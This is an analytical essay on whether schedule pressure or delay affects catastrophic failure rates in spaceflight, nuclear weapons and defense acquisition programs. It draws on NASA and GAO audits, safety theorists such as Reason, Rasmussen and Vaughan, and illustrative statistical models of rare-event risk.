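# Speed and Caution in High-Stakes Technology Programs: Evidence from Spaceflight, Nuclear Weapons and Defense Acquisition

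## What counts as speed, caution and catastrophic error

Government agencies and a few very large companies run most of the programs that build crewed spacecraft, nuclear weapons and major weapons systems. These programs usually take many years, and a failure can kill a crew, destroy a machine worth billions of dollars or release radioactive material. People who study them disagree about whether taking longer makes failures rarer. Some think that haste causes disasters and that more time lets engineers find faults. Others think most of the extra time goes to paperwork and waiting, so a slow program is about as risky as a fast one. A third group thinks pace matters less than how an organization works, and above all whether anyone can stop a launch.

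It is hard to compare the safety of fast and slow programs by counting their accidents. "Fast" has several meanings, and a program that is fast in one sense is often slow in another. Catastrophes are also so rare that even a long record is weak evidence of their true frequency.

### Four meanings of speed

Cycle time is the time from a program's formal start to its first usable product. *Acquisition Cycle Time* (Tate, 2016) found a median of roughly eight years across about 100 major US weapons programs, with no upward trend since the late 1980s. Cadence is how often an organization launches, tests, produces or releases something. Schedule pressure is the push to finish work in less time than the people doing it think it needs. Delay is the time a program takes beyond its planned schedule.

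Delay therefore depends on the plan as much as on the work. Tate, an analyst at the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses, scored each program's optimism by comparing its forecast with the average for similar systems. A six-year forecast where the average is eight years scores (8 − 6)/8, or 25 percent. Programs with more optimistic forecasts had larger overruns, and the overruns were on average larger than the optimism scores. Tate suspected a deeper problem or knock-on effects. Part of the gap may be arithmetic, because an overrun is measured against the forecast, so a six-year plan that takes the usual eight years has overrun by 33 percent. A program can thus count as badly late even if it takes no longer than similar programs usually do. Some planned dates were not even estimates, such as the delivery date the US Army fixed for its Ground Combat Vehicle before anyone had identified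 a design concept.

A program can also be both late and rushed. Starliner is Boeing's capsule for carrying NASA astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA awarded contracts to Boeing and its competitor SpaceX in 2014, and both companies originally planned to have certified vehicles in 2017, according to the Government Accountability Office's *NASA Commercial Crew Program* (2019). An earlier GAO audit with the same title had already listed "aggressive schedules" among three risks of further delay. Boeing first flew a crew in June 2024. In *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, NASA's Office of Inspector General counted six years of delays and did not expect certification before 2027.

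By cycle time, then, Starliner is a very slow program, but the people working on it did not experience it that way. In *Message from Jared Isaacman* (2026), NASA's administrator told staff that more than thirty scheduled launch attempts had created "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". The investigators, quoted by SpaceQ (2026), blamed "persistent proximity to launch over several years" for causing stress and fatigue and restricting efforts to reduce risk. A team whose launch is always a few weeks away has little room to begin a six-month test campaign. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which examined the loss of a Space Shuttle in 2003, described a related problem, in which delays left less time for the remaining work because the end date was fixed.

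### Caution and waiting

Caution is effort to find and prevent failure. It includes tests, reviews, the power to stop work, and margin, meaning more strength, time, money or capacity than the plan needs. Most of these take time, so people treat a long schedule as a sign of caution, even though a program can also take longer because it is waiting for funds.

A program can be delayed and still become less cautious in one respect, as happened with Dragonfly, a NASA rotorcraft bound for Saturn's moon Titan. Its launch slipped from April 2026 to July 2028. NASA OIG's *NASA's Management of the Dragonfly Project* (2025) traces the slip largely to four replans that NASA ordered between 2019 and 2023. The justifications included the pandemic, supply chains, a change of rocket, inflation and expected funding shortfalls, but not a decision to test more. NASA then let the project enter its next phase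 with smaller cash reserves than it should have had, and the laboratory building the craft planned to cope partly by postponing development and testing. The report warns that this can mean finding risks late, when they cost more to fix.

Reviews are harder to judge. GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (2015) surveyed 24 US weapons programs and found that they had spent over two years, on average, completing the documents for their latest milestone decision. Officials rated only about half of the requirements as high value. The review process could involve as many as 56 organizations at eight levels, and most program managers thought it added high value to only a tenth of the documents. Much of this was probably needless delay rather than caution. But the managers were judging reviews of their own programs, and a review that catches one fatal fault in twenty years would look worthless to nearly every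 manager who went through it.

### What counts as a catastrophe

A catastrophic error is a failure that kills people, destroys the mission or system, or releases dangerous material. Unlike most cases, Starliner's crewed flight is hard to classify. Thrusters failed as the capsule approached the space station, and for a time the crew could not fully control it. They regained control and docked, but later returned in a SpaceX capsule, while Starliner landed empty.

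NASA at first declared no mishap, although Isaacman said the cost was one hundred times the threshold for Type A, the agency's most serious class. He added that concern for the program's reputation had influenced that choice. NASA took 21 months to reclassify the flight, according to the inspector general. It cited the loss of maneuverability and the financial damage, and acknowledged that nobody had been hurt. The Apollo 1 fire and the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents carry the same label, according to Michigan Public's *NASA chief blasts Boeing, space agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026), so a tally of Type A mishaps groups a flight with no injuries with three accidents that killed seventeen people. Starliner's flight was a near miss under the definition above, but a tally of Type A mishaps made in 2025 would have omitted it because NASA had not yet reclassified it.

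Whether a faster organization is safer can also depend on whether risk is measured per launch or per year. Suppose one organization launches 50 times a year with a 1 percent chance of failure each time, and another launches five times a year with a 4 percent chance. The first has the more reliable rocket, but its chance of at least one failure in a year is about 39 percent, compared with 18 percent for the second.

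### A model of the trade-off

Suppose a program spends T years before first use. Let p(T) be the chance of a catastrophe after that much preparation, L the loss if it happens, and d the cost of each year's delay. Then:

expected harm = p(T) × L + d × T

Delay is a loss even when nobody gets hurt. Dragonfly's growing cost and late launch helped create a gap of at least twelve years in a series of NASA missions that used to fly every five years. According to Tate, the US Marine Corps had been trying since 1995 to acquire a fast amphibious troop carrier, and in 2016 it did not expect to have one before 2025.

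This illustrative example uses invented numbers, with p(T) = 0.02 + 0.3e^(−T), L = 100 and d = 2. Risk starts at 32 percent, falls quickly at first, and then levels off towards 2 percent, never falling below it however long the delay. A year's delay causes a fiftieth as much loss as a catastrophe.

| Years spent (T) | Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss from catastrophe | Cost of delay | Total expected harm |
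|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 13.0 | 2.0 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 6.1% | 6.1 | 4.0 | 10.1 |
| 2.7 | 4.0% | 4.0 | 5.4 | 9.4 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 2.2 | 10.0 | 12.2 |

The best time to stop is when one more year would reduce expected loss by exactly as much as the delay would add. This happens when 30e^(−T) = 2, so T = ln 15, or about 2.7 years. Continuing to five years lowers the risk of catastrophe from 4 percent to 2.2 percent but is worse overall, because the extra delay adds 4.6 units of loss and the extra safety removes only 1.8. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the best time to stop would move only from 2.7 years to 5.

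The three views differ on the shape of p(T) and on where real programs sit on it. People who blame haste think many programs stop on the steep early part, where another year would prevent a good share of the disasters. Those who see mostly wasted time place the typical state program far out on the flat part. In the organizational view, the height of the curve differs so much between organizations that moving along it matters little. In the example, an organization that cut the floor from 2 percent to 1 percent would avoid one unit of harm at every date, and its best date would stay at 2.7 years.

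The curve may not be smooth, either. Tate describes a model of software projects, published by Lawrence Putnam in 1978, in which each set of requirements has a natural, most efficient duration. Teams that try to go faster finish work before they have discovered everything that needs doing, and then have to redo it. In the model, projects given far less time than the natural duration generally fail. Putnam modeled cost and completion, not accidents, but if p(T) has a similar threshold, a program could hurry modestly with little added risk, and hurrying slightly more would make catastrophe much more likely.

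A more awkward problem is that the formula treats every year as a working year. A year lost to a funding gap adds to d × T without changing p. On a program like Starliner, some of the later years may even have raised p.

### Why rare failures resist measurement

The argument is hard to settle because researchers can't observe p(T) directly. They have to infer it from accidents, and there are very few. NASA lost two Space Shuttles in 135 flights, a rate of about 1.5 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit this record reasonably well, runs from about 0.2 percent to about 5 percent. The Shuttle's true loss rate could therefore have been much lower or much higher than the observed one.

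Comparing two programs is even harder. Suppose slow programs lose 1 percent of their flights and fast ones lose 2 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance threshold, a study would need about 2,300 flights in each group, and the Shuttle flew only 135 times in thirty years.

A record without failures is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a system has a true failure rate p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n. The statistician Hanley published this "rule of three" in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons tempted to call a technique safe because nothing has yet gone wrong. By the inspector general's count, SpaceX's Crew Dragon had completed 12 crewed missions, for which the rule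 gives an upper bound of 25 percent (22 percent if calculated exactly). Crew Dragon would need about 200 flights without a loss to bring the bound below the Shuttle's observed loss rate of 1.5 percent.

This is partly why insiders can hold very different beliefs about risk for years. Jones (2015), in *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions*, recounts that before the first Shuttle loss, working engineers put the chance of disaster near 1 in 100 per flight and managers put it near 1 in 100,000. Twenty safe flights in a row would have done little to show which group was right, because such a run has an 82 percent chance of happening if the engineers are right and is almost certain if the managers are.

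Assuming one true rate is also a simplification. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, recalculated the Shuttle's risk at successive milestones and found that it barely fell over the first 25 flights, then dropped in steps after major events such as the accidents, by almost a factor of ten over the program's life. The interval of 0.2 to 5 percent therefore describes an average over what were, in effect, several vehicles. Researchers can count more events by including partial failures and close calls, but those counts depend on what someone decided to record, as with Starliner.

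### What else differs between fast and slow programs

Even with enough flights to compare, fast and slow programs would differ in much besides pace, most obviously in difficulty. Complex systems take longer to build and have more ways to fail. If simple probes took three years and failed 5 percent of the time, while ambitious ones took seven years and failed 15 percent of the time, the slow programs would fail three times as often. This could happen even if an extra year of testing would have made every probe safer.

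Technical problems also slow programs down. Starliner was slow largely because its tests kept turning up faults. Crew Dragon was faster and has a much better record, with the same customer, the same task and a contract from the same year, but this comparison gives little evidence of how a faster or slower pace would have affected Starliner.

A shortage of money can both lengthen a schedule and lead a project to postpone testing, as the Dragonfly project planned to do, so that faults may come to light late. This can make slow programs look more dangerous than slowness alone would make them. Technology maturity, how far a technology has been shown to work in conditions like those of its intended use, can also distort comparisons between fast and slow programs. Cross and Vesely note in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new rockets have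 failed far more often in their early flights than risk models predicted, because the models describe a mature vehicle after testing and flight have removed its early faults. An organization that launches often gets past those early flights sooner, so its average failure rate falls whether or not it took more care.

Secrecy probably biases the record in favor of speed. GAO found that some classified programs used fewer documents and reviews than ordinary ones. If those programs' failures stay classified, outsiders will hear about the quick deliveries but not the accidents.

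Another problem is the habit of studying only accidents. Jones cites a NASA board that examined eight investigations of failed missions and found inadequate reviews in six and insufficient testing in six. These figures mean little without an equally close look at missions that succeeded. If three quarters of those also had inadequate reviews, inadequate reviews would not explain the failures. Jones points out that investigators almost always find a convincing cause, which seems obvious only afterwards. To test whether failures are bad luck, he suggests choosing an acceptable failure rate in advance and then checking whether failures occur at about that rate.

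The data exclude cancelled programs. Tate notes that most of these would have taken longer than average, so leaving them out makes programs look faster than they are. The omission can be large. Between 1995 and 2009, only about a quarter of the US Army's spending on development, testing and evaluation went to programs that delivered something soldiers could use. Cancelled programs also had no accidents in service, and nobody can say how many they would have had.

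## The view that haste causes disasters

People who blame haste for disasters argue that a program under schedule pressure gives up safety in small steps, each of which looks reasonable to the people taking it. They say this happens because everyone in the program notices a missed launch date, while a thinner safety margin usually has no visible effect. They rarely accuse the rushed engineers of carelessness.

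### Production and protection

The psychologist James Reason gave this argument its best-known form. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) pointed out that every organization divides limited money, people and time between production and safety. He thought the two goals were compatible in the long run but competed in the short run. Production tends to win, partly because money spent on it has a fairly certain return, while money spent on safety may make no noticeable difference for years because chance plays such a large part in whether accidents happen. Managers also learn quickly and clearly whether production is going well, whereas news about safety is intermittent and often misleading until something terrible happens.

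Suppose a manager cancels a two-week test that had a one in fifty chance of catching a fatal fault. The program saves two weeks, and 49 times out of 50 nobody has reason to regret the decision, so the manager concludes that cancelling tests works.

Reason's *Achieving a safe culture* borrows the organizational theorist Karl Weick's description of safety as a "dynamic non-event". Keeping a dangerous system stable takes constant work, but people see only that nothing has happened, and they assume that nothing will happen if they carry on as before. An accident or a bad scare changes this for a while. Then, as Reason wrote in *In Search of Safety*, managers "forget to be afraid" and move resources back to production. He thought organizations should treat a long period without accidents as a time of heightened danger. The space historian Andrew Chaikin teaches NASA engineers much the same thing.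 In *The Next Accident*, he argues that schedule pressure distorts how decision makers perceive risk, and that the awareness an accident brings "has a shelf life".

Reason called the weaknesses that build up in this way latent failures, meaning decisions whose harm stays hidden until a local event triggers it. One of his examples was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving harbor with its bow doors open. Leaving them open was an oversight, but the crew was overworked and understaffed, and managers were pressing it to keep to a tight timetable.

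### Drift toward an unseen boundary

Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial safety at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, explained why such weaknesses might build up even when nobody decides to take a risk. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. The organization goes bankrupt beyond the first, the workload becomes unbearable beyond the second, and operation is no longer safe beyond the third.

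Instructions never settle every detail of a job, so people constantly try small variations in how they work. Rasmussen compared these variations to the random motion of gas molecules. Managers push to cut costs, which moves practice away from bankruptcy, and workers look for easier methods, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures steadily move practice toward the limit of safe operation. Safety campaigns push the other way, but in Rasmussen's account they work only as long as they continue. If practice crosses the limit and the step is irreversible, an accident may follow.

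People could stop in time if they knew where the limit was, but it is hard to see because dangerous systems usually have several layers of defense, and breaching one has no immediate effect. How far one person can safely go also depends on which defenses others have already weakened. Rasmussen traced the Zeebrugge accident to decisions about added equipment, truck loads, passenger numbers, docking and crew working patterns. Different people made these decisions in different places, and none could easily see the combined effect. Most were trying to save time or money.

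Pressure to save time can weaken several defenses at once, greatly increasing the risk that they all fail together. In a hypothetical system with three independent defenses, each out of action 1 percent of the time, all three will be down together one time in a million. If time pressure raises each figure to 10 percent, that chance rises a thousandfold, to one in a thousand. The people responsible for each defense may still see little cause for alarm, because it works nine times out of ten.

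A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduced the drift Rasmussen described. This checks the logic of his argument but does not replace accident data.

Rasmussen's model supports the case against haste only indirectly. It describes pressure to reduce cost and effort, and a deadline is only one source of that pressure. A program with a generous schedule and a shrinking budget would also drift toward unsafe operation. Rasmussen also doubted that wider safety margins would last, because people adapt to them and use them up. By the same reasoning, a program that gets an extra year may soon fill it with extra work. Rasmussen preferred to make the limits of safe operation visible and let people practice working near them.

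### Trading thoroughness for speed

Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, described the everyday choice behind this drift in *The ETTO Principle* (2009). The choice, which he called the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, is how to divide time and effort between preparing an activity and doing it. People favor thoroughness when safety and quality matter most, and efficiency when output matters most. Nobody can maximize both at once, and an activity needs at least a little of each to succeed.

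This claim means only that an organization cannot be as fast as possible and as careful as possible at the same time. Most organizations are probably far from either limit, so one that abolishes a useless review can become faster without becoming less careful. An organization has to choose between more speed and more caution only after it has eliminated such waste.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied what happens when people repeatedly make such choices about the same fault. She introduced the term normalization of deviance for the gradual acceptance of a known fault because it has not yet caused an accident. Her cases were two Space Shuttle faults that the design specifications did not allow: the damaged booster seals that destroyed *Challenger* and the falling foam that destroyed *Columbia*.

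As Vaughan explains in *NASA Cultures*, engineers examined the first damage, calculated that the design could tolerate more, and accepted it, which set a precedent for the next decision. The warnings that followed were hard to interpret. Some were mixed, because a flight with little or no damage might follow one with damage, suggesting that the engineers had solved the problem. Others were weak, because they arose in circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur. Eventually the damage became so common that engineers took it as a sign that the vehicle was behaving as expected.

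In Vaughan's account, schedule pressure played a limited part in this. NASA stopped flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but the schedule left no time for a thorough study of an ambiguous problem that the Shuttle seemed to be surviving. If Vaughan is right, haste does the most damage when nobody knows whether a fault is dangerous, because nobody can yet justify the time needed to find out.

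### Leveson's model of NASA

A group at MIT led by the engineer Nancy Leveson tried to put into equations an argument similar to those Reason, Rasmussen and Vaughan had made in words. NASA wanted to know whether the group's methods could help manage risk in Constellation, its program to build successors to the Shuttle. *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis for NASA’s Constellation* (Dulac, Owens and colleagues, 2007) presents the group's system-dynamics model, a simulation made of feedback loops in which each quantity changes others that eventually change it in return.

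They introduced the loops one at a time, using an imaginary project with 1,000 tasks to finish in 100 months. In month 30 the project loses a fifth of its capacity to do work:

1. Delay leads managers to apply pressure, and people work faster. With only this loop, managers who respond to the accumulated delay can bring the project back on schedule.
2. Pressure also causes fatigue, which lowers productivity. The project no longer catches up.
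3. Tired people make subtle mistakes. Some finished tasks need doing again, which adds to the delay.
4. Managers under pressure give priority to visible hardware over safety analysis and over integration, the work of making the parts function together. Designers then make decisions without the results of that analysis, and even more work needs redoing.

The fourth loop had the largest effect, raising the share of tasks needing rework about tenfold. When a fault turns up late, managers must either delay the project further or waive the safety requirement, and a waiver leaves the fault for the operators to work around.

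The group then varied the pressure managers applied when work fell behind, from none to high. Higher pressure changed completion time by less than 2 percent, about two months on an eight-year project, but sharply lowered the safety score. Giving safety analysis high priority raised the score and also reduced cost, because less work had to be redone. If real programs behave like this, schedule pressure makes them considerably less safe and saves almost no time.

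For their model, Dulac and colleagues used public data on NASA's budgets and staffing, and interviewed 44 employees. In 38 of the 41 interviews, employees checked part of the model and suggested corrections. But the group did not measure how much a given amount of pressure increased errors at NASA, or how many accidents followed. They based the links between pressure, fatigue and neglected safety work on interviews, earlier research and accident reports.

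The safety score combines the share of hazard analyses that designers used, the quality of those analyses, and the share of designs that fully met safety requirements. Dulac and colleagues warned that it is not an accident rate, so doubling the score would not mean half as many accidents. The score largely measures safety work, and the modelers assumed that pressure reduces safety work, so the score was bound to fall under pressure. The tiny saving in time is more interesting because it was less obvious in advance, although it also depends on how much rework the modelers assumed.

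Several of the NASA employees thought some pressure was useful because people lose motivation with too little of it. The modelers accepted this, so the careful version of the view is that pressure becomes harmful beyond some point. Nobody in the study identified that point for a real program.

Another set of runs kept an eight-year deadline and varied the work and the resources. A project with six years' worth of requirements and 20 percent more resources than planned finished earlier and scored higher on safety than one with ten years' worth of requirements and 20 percent fewer resources. In this model, haste means having too much work for the available time and resources, so a short program can be less hurried than a long one if it attempts much less.

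### What the view predicts

If haste causes disasters, failures should become more common after a program's deadline is tightened, or after it loses staff but keeps the same deadline. Records from before the failures should show managers waiving tests and overruling objections. Starliner's long delays don't contradict this view, because a late program can still be under schedule pressure. Reason's account also predicts that failures should become rarer after a major accident, then return as the fear fades.

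The effect of haste may be hard to detect because it can be delayed. In an earlier model of the *Columbia* accident, Leveson's group included a long gap between cuts to safety work and the resulting harm. During the gap, managers see no accidents, conclude that the cuts were harmless, and make more. A study that looked only at the year after a deadline moved could miss the effect.

Some of the expected warning signs are also unreliable. In the group's simulation of the Shuttle program, the number of problems under investigation rose with risk, but waivers piled up only after risk had risen. Objections can be missing altogether. Vaughan found a series of worried memos about the booster seals but none about the foam, which engineers had regarded as a maintenance matter from the start. When a fault has come to seem completely normal, there may be nobody who objects to it. This explanation is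 plausible, but it makes the view harder to refute, because defenders can count both protest and silence as evidence of pressure.

### The objection from hindsight

Almost every large program has deadlines, and most have people who think the deadlines are too tight. An investigator would probably find schedule pressure in a successful program too, so studying only accidents is an especially serious problem here.

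Suppose 5 percent of programs end in catastrophe, and schedule pressure is present in 95 percent of those and 90 percent of the others. Learning that a program was under pressure should raise the estimated chance of catastrophe from 5 percent to about 5.3 percent. A rarer sign would be much more informative. If managers had waived a major test in 60 percent of the failed programs and 20 percent of the successful ones, learning of a waiver would raise the estimate to nearly 14 percent. These figures are invented, and the real ones are mostly unknown because few people investigate successful programs.

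The theorists themselves provide some of the strongest support for this objection. Rasmussen observed that workers practically never follow rules to the letter, so after any accident it is easy to find someone who broke one. Hollnagel rejects the assumption that failures and successes have different origins. In his view, people cut corners all the time, and the work usually goes well. Reason said that his own theory would fail if investigators could identify latent failures only after the event.

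Defenders can reasonably reply that Vaughan warned against "the luxuries of retrospection" and reconstructed decisions in the order people made them, using what they knew at the time. This guards against treating an ambiguous warning as an obvious one. But she still chose programs that had ended in disaster, so her work lacks a comparison with programs that had not.

Reason wanted indicators that investigators could measure in advance and then compare with accident rates across many systems. He cited a 1983 study by Urban Kjellén of companies matched on other characteristics, in which top managers' concern for safety best distinguished the safe companies from the unsafe ones, followed by an effective system for collecting safety information. The study is better evidence than another accident report because it includes safe companies. It supports Reason's belief that safety has measurable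 causes, but neither of the two it identified is schedule pressure.

The most promising reply is that pressure varies, even though every program has deadlines. A launch date can move up, a budget can shrink, and a production target can double. If haste is dangerous, failures should become more common after such changes, allowing for a lag, and should be rarer in similar programs with more slack. Researchers can keep hindsight from creating this pattern by measuring the pressure before they know the outcome. The theories give good reasons to expect the pattern, but the models and case histories behind them cannot establish how large the effect of haste is, or whether it is large enough to justify years of delay.

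## The view that slow programs gain delay and little safety

Critics of slow programs accept that rushing can kill people, but they doubt that taking ten years instead of five to develop a weapon or spacecraft makes anyone safer. Some think the extra years add dangers. Requirements accumulate during a long program, adding parts that can fail. Tests and flights are rare, so engineers learn slowly. Experienced people leave, and suppliers stop making components. People waiting for the new system keep using the old one, which may be worse.

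### Short schedules and simple designs

Dan Ward, who spent more than twenty years as a US Air Force officer, mostly buying technology, thinks tight limits on time and money produce better machines because they leave no room for anything inessential. In *Incentives For Constraint Within Defense Acquisition Programs*, Ward (2015) told a Senate committee about the JDAM, a guided bomb. The Air Force's chief of staff required only that it work, hit the target and cost under $40,000, and it cost about $17,000. "Long timelines increase exposure to change," Ward argued. Threats, technologies and leaders change during development, and the program office revises the design to keep up, which takes more time and exposes the program to more change.

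The revisions matter for safety because they tend to make a machine more complicated. Ward argued in *How to Ignite Innovation with F.I.R.E* that longer schedules give teams more chances to add features, and that the results are "less reliable and harder to maintain". Suppose a machine fails if any one of its parts fails, and each part works 99.9 percent of the time. With 100 parts the machine works about 90 percent of the time, and with 200 parts about 82 percent.

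In the illustrative model of the trade-off, the chance of catastrophe fell towards 2 percent and stayed there. If added features raised that chance by one percentage point a year, it would fall to a minimum of about 6.4 percent after 3.4 years, then rise to 12 percent by the tenth year. Beyond that minimum, more time would make the program more dangerous, even without counting the harm from delay.

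But some added parts reduce risk. A backup valve complicates a spacecraft but makes it safer if either valve can do the job alone. A team forced to drop features to meet a deadline may drop the backup valve.

Before Ward, the President's Blue Ribbon Commission on Defense Management, usually called the Packard Commission, also blamed long schedules for overcomplicated weapons. Its report *A Formula for Action* (1986) described a similar loop. Military users who expected to wait fifteen years for equipment overstated the threat to be safe, and so asked for features that cost far more than they were worth. Those features then made the wait longer. The commission called a cycle of ten to fifteen years the central problem of weapons buying. It listed high cost, obsolete technology and unnecessary features among the harms, but not accidents.

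### Flying more often

NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, partly blamed the long gap between launches for recurring technical problems in Artemis, the agency's program to return astronauts to the Moon. The program's rocket first flew in 2022, without a crew, after hydrogen leaks and problems with helium flow. Similar problems appeared more than three years later as NASA prepared the second rocket. "You lose muscle memory," Isaacman said at a February 2026 news conference, transcribed in Rev's *Artemis Update*. He wondered whether skilled staff would stay another three years for the next launch. He also noted that NASA had averaged a launch about every three months from its first crewed flights through the Shuttle.

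His remedy was to fly about every ten months, keep the rocket's design the same and attempt less on each flight. NASA (2026) changed Artemis III from the first landing to a 2027 test in Earth orbit, where the crew capsule will try to dock with one or both commercial landers. The landing moved to Artemis IV in 2028. NASASpaceflight (2026) compared the new mission to Apollo 9, which tested the Apollo lander near Earth before anyone tried to land on the Moon. Under the plan NASA would fly more often, but it would also add a test flight before the landing, so much of the plan's safety appeal comes from extra caution.

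Flying more often helps engineers find intermittent faults. Suppose a fault appears in one flight out of five. A rocket that flies every three years makes three flights in nine years, which gives engineers a 49 percent chance of seeing the fault. At one flight every ten months, they would see ten flights in that time, and the chance would be 89 percent. On a crewed rocket, the first sign of a fault may be an accident, which is a good reason to try new equipment in Earth orbit, where a crew can get home quickly.

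The Artemis leaks support this view less than they seem to. Isaacman himself asked whether NASA had found the root cause after the first flight. If it had not, the leaks could have returned even if the next rocket had flown sooner, and a tighter schedule would have left less time to look for the cause.

By October Isaacman was putting the case more strongly, saying in a speech that NASA would not delude itself that "more time, more money, and flying less somehow make our work safer" (Cowing, 2026, *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*). His model was the nine months between Apollo 7 and the first Moon landing. Those months followed a 21-month pause in crewed flight after the Apollo 1 fire, during which NASA redesigned the capsule.

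Frequent flights also create deadlines. In a memo to staff that September, reproduced in *"Lengthy Note" From Jared Isaacman To NASA* (Cowing, 2026), Isaacman wrote that senior managers were "putting pressure on the suppliers" to get valves and other parts back on schedule. People who blame haste for disasters would want to know whether those suppliers skipped anything.

### The danger of waiting

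The Pentagon argues that delays in getting new weapons endanger soldiers. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an overhaul of weapons buying in November 2025. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in the speech, transcribed in Rev's *Hegseth at National War College*. Acquisition risk is roughly the chance that a purchase goes wrong, and operational risk is the chance that forces fail or die for lack of a good weapon. He wanted troops to have an "85% solution" now instead of a perfect one that never finishes testing. He also complained that the existing process left them with "old, unreliable legacy systems".

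The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* argues that contractors build superb weapons in small numbers while relying on obsolescent parts and outdated manufacturing. It calls for fewer approvals and less oversight of testing, but also for more testers and better test ranges.

Delay can lead to deaths. Suppose accidents in an old helicopter kill three people a year and its replacement would kill one. Two more years of testing would then mean four more deaths. If the testing cut the new helicopter's toll from 1 to 0.7 deaths a year, it would save six lives over twenty years of service, which would justify the delay. If it cut the toll only to 0.9, it would save two lives, and the military should have fielded the helicopter sooner. Whether a delay is justified therefore depends on how dangerous the old system is and how much safer the extra testing makes the new one. Hegseth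 gave no figures for either.

Hegseth openly accepts more risk in buying weapons to get them sooner. His argument is mostly about the danger of losing battles, so it could be right even if faster programs had more accidents. Ward denies that such a trade is necessary, and Isaacman thinks flying more often is itself safer, so a fast program with more accidents would count against both of their views.

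Nuclear weapons are a harder case because an accident with one could do far more damage than a truck accident. Arms Control Today's *Pentagon, Congress Push Military Acquisition Changes* reports that the Pentagon has begun using faster buying methods for a nuclear-capable cruise missile. Hegseth wanted programs to set firm delivery dates, cost ceilings and reasonable standards of effectiveness, and to allow trade-offs in every other attribute. Taken literally, that would allow trade-offs in safety, although the strategy also promises safe systems.

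### What layers of review catch

Isaacman and Hegseth both attack layers of process, and the Packard Commission explained how those layers might do harm. It described program managers under pressure from advocates for reliability, maintainability, small businesses and other interests. Each advocate could demand changes, but none had to answer for the finished weapon's cost, schedule or performance. The result was a system in which "everyone is responsible, and no one is responsible". The complaint was older than the commission, as the *Defense Acquisition Performance Assessment* (2006) credits almost the same words to an earlier study by Gil Fitzhugh.

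Spreading responsibility can make each check weaker. An engineer who knows that five offices will read a document may leave a doubtful calculation for them to catch, and each office may assume that another has checked it. Suppose one careful reviewer finds half of all serious faults. Five who work independently and just as carefully would miss about 3 percent. But if each relies on the others and finds a tenth of the faults, the five together would miss about 59 percent, more than the 50 percent that one careful reviewer would miss.

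There is little evidence on what reviews catch. Hegseth said that the military's process for approving requirements often took over 300 days per document and involved dozens of reviewers, most of whom added little or no value. Those reviewers were deciding what a weapon should do, so we can learn little about safety reviews from their slowness. Program managers' low ratings of reviews in GAO's survey are also weak evidence, because the managers were judging checks on their own work. The NASA board found inadequate reviews in most of the failed missions it examined. This is evidence that reviews miss things, which could be a reason to have fewer reviews or better ones.

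A fairer test would count the faults each layer found that earlier layers had missed. An organization could also plant known errors in its documents and see which reviewers noticed. If the fourth and fifth reviewers found almost nothing, it could drop them with little loss, but it would still have to watch for the rare fault that only a late reviewer would catch.

The commission still favored checks. It admired commercial firms that built prototypes and tested them in realistic conditions before production, and that sometimes appointed a "red team" to look for pitfalls. The 2025 strategy goes further in concentrating authority. Under it, the engineers who certify designs would be accountable to program leaders and would help reduce the amount of testing. This would make it clearer who is responsible for a decision, but it would also make it harder for those engineers to insist on a delay,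 because they would answer to the people responsible for the schedule.

### How to test for wasted time

If the critics are right, a longer cycle time should reduce failures only up to a point among programs of similar difficulty. The programs with the most tests and flights should be the safest, however many years they take. Old faults should return less often when flights are closer together, and removing a redundant review should not let more faults into service.

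Reformers have had many chances to test this view, because each round of reform changed the rules on a known date and researchers can compare failures before and after. Schwartz (2026) points out in *Department of War Acquisition Reform* that the ideas in the new strategy are not new. Hegseth opened his speech with passages that Donald Rumsfeld, an earlier defense secretary, had delivered in September 2001.

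Critics of slow programs would need thousands of flights to detect even a doubling of the loss rate from 1 to 2 percent. With 100 flights from each group, slow programs with the 1 percent rate would lose at least as many as fast ones about 39 percent of the time, and a critic could take that as proof that the extra years were wasted. Before looking at the results, critics also need to state the point at which more time stops helping, because otherwise they can always move it to fit the results.

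### Examples chosen for success

The critics mostly cite successes. The Packard Commission openly looked for examples of excellence, and relied on a study that compared typical defense programs with successful commercial ones, such as the Boeing 767 airliner. The commercial programs took about half as long, but because the study chose successful ones, it could not show how often fast commercial projects fail. The commission also found several defense programs that had moved just as quickly under special procedures, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles. These programs show that a government can build complex weapons quickly, but not how such attempts usually turn out.

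Ward's own research did better on this point. Ward (2009), in *The Effect of Values on System Development Project Outcomes*, studied 22 military and NASA projects, including quick failures and slow successes, and scored how far their teams valued being fast, inexpensive, simple and tiny. He used five co-evaluators to make the scoring more objective, although one had helped lay the foundations of the research. The projects included the F-16 fighter and the V-22 tiltrotor aircraft, so the evaluators probably knew the outcomes of many of them, which could have biased their scores. Ward judged projects by whether the system was ready when needed and worked when used, rather than by the number of accidents.

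Ward's definition of success can also be generous. In a column for Breaking Defense, he suggested that NASA's cancellation of a small satellite called Clark, whose projected costs had grown 23 percent, might count as a success for its low-cost approach. He has a point, because cancelling a satellite hurts nobody and frees money for another. But if both launches and cancellations can count as successes, judging the approach requires some other criterion for failure.

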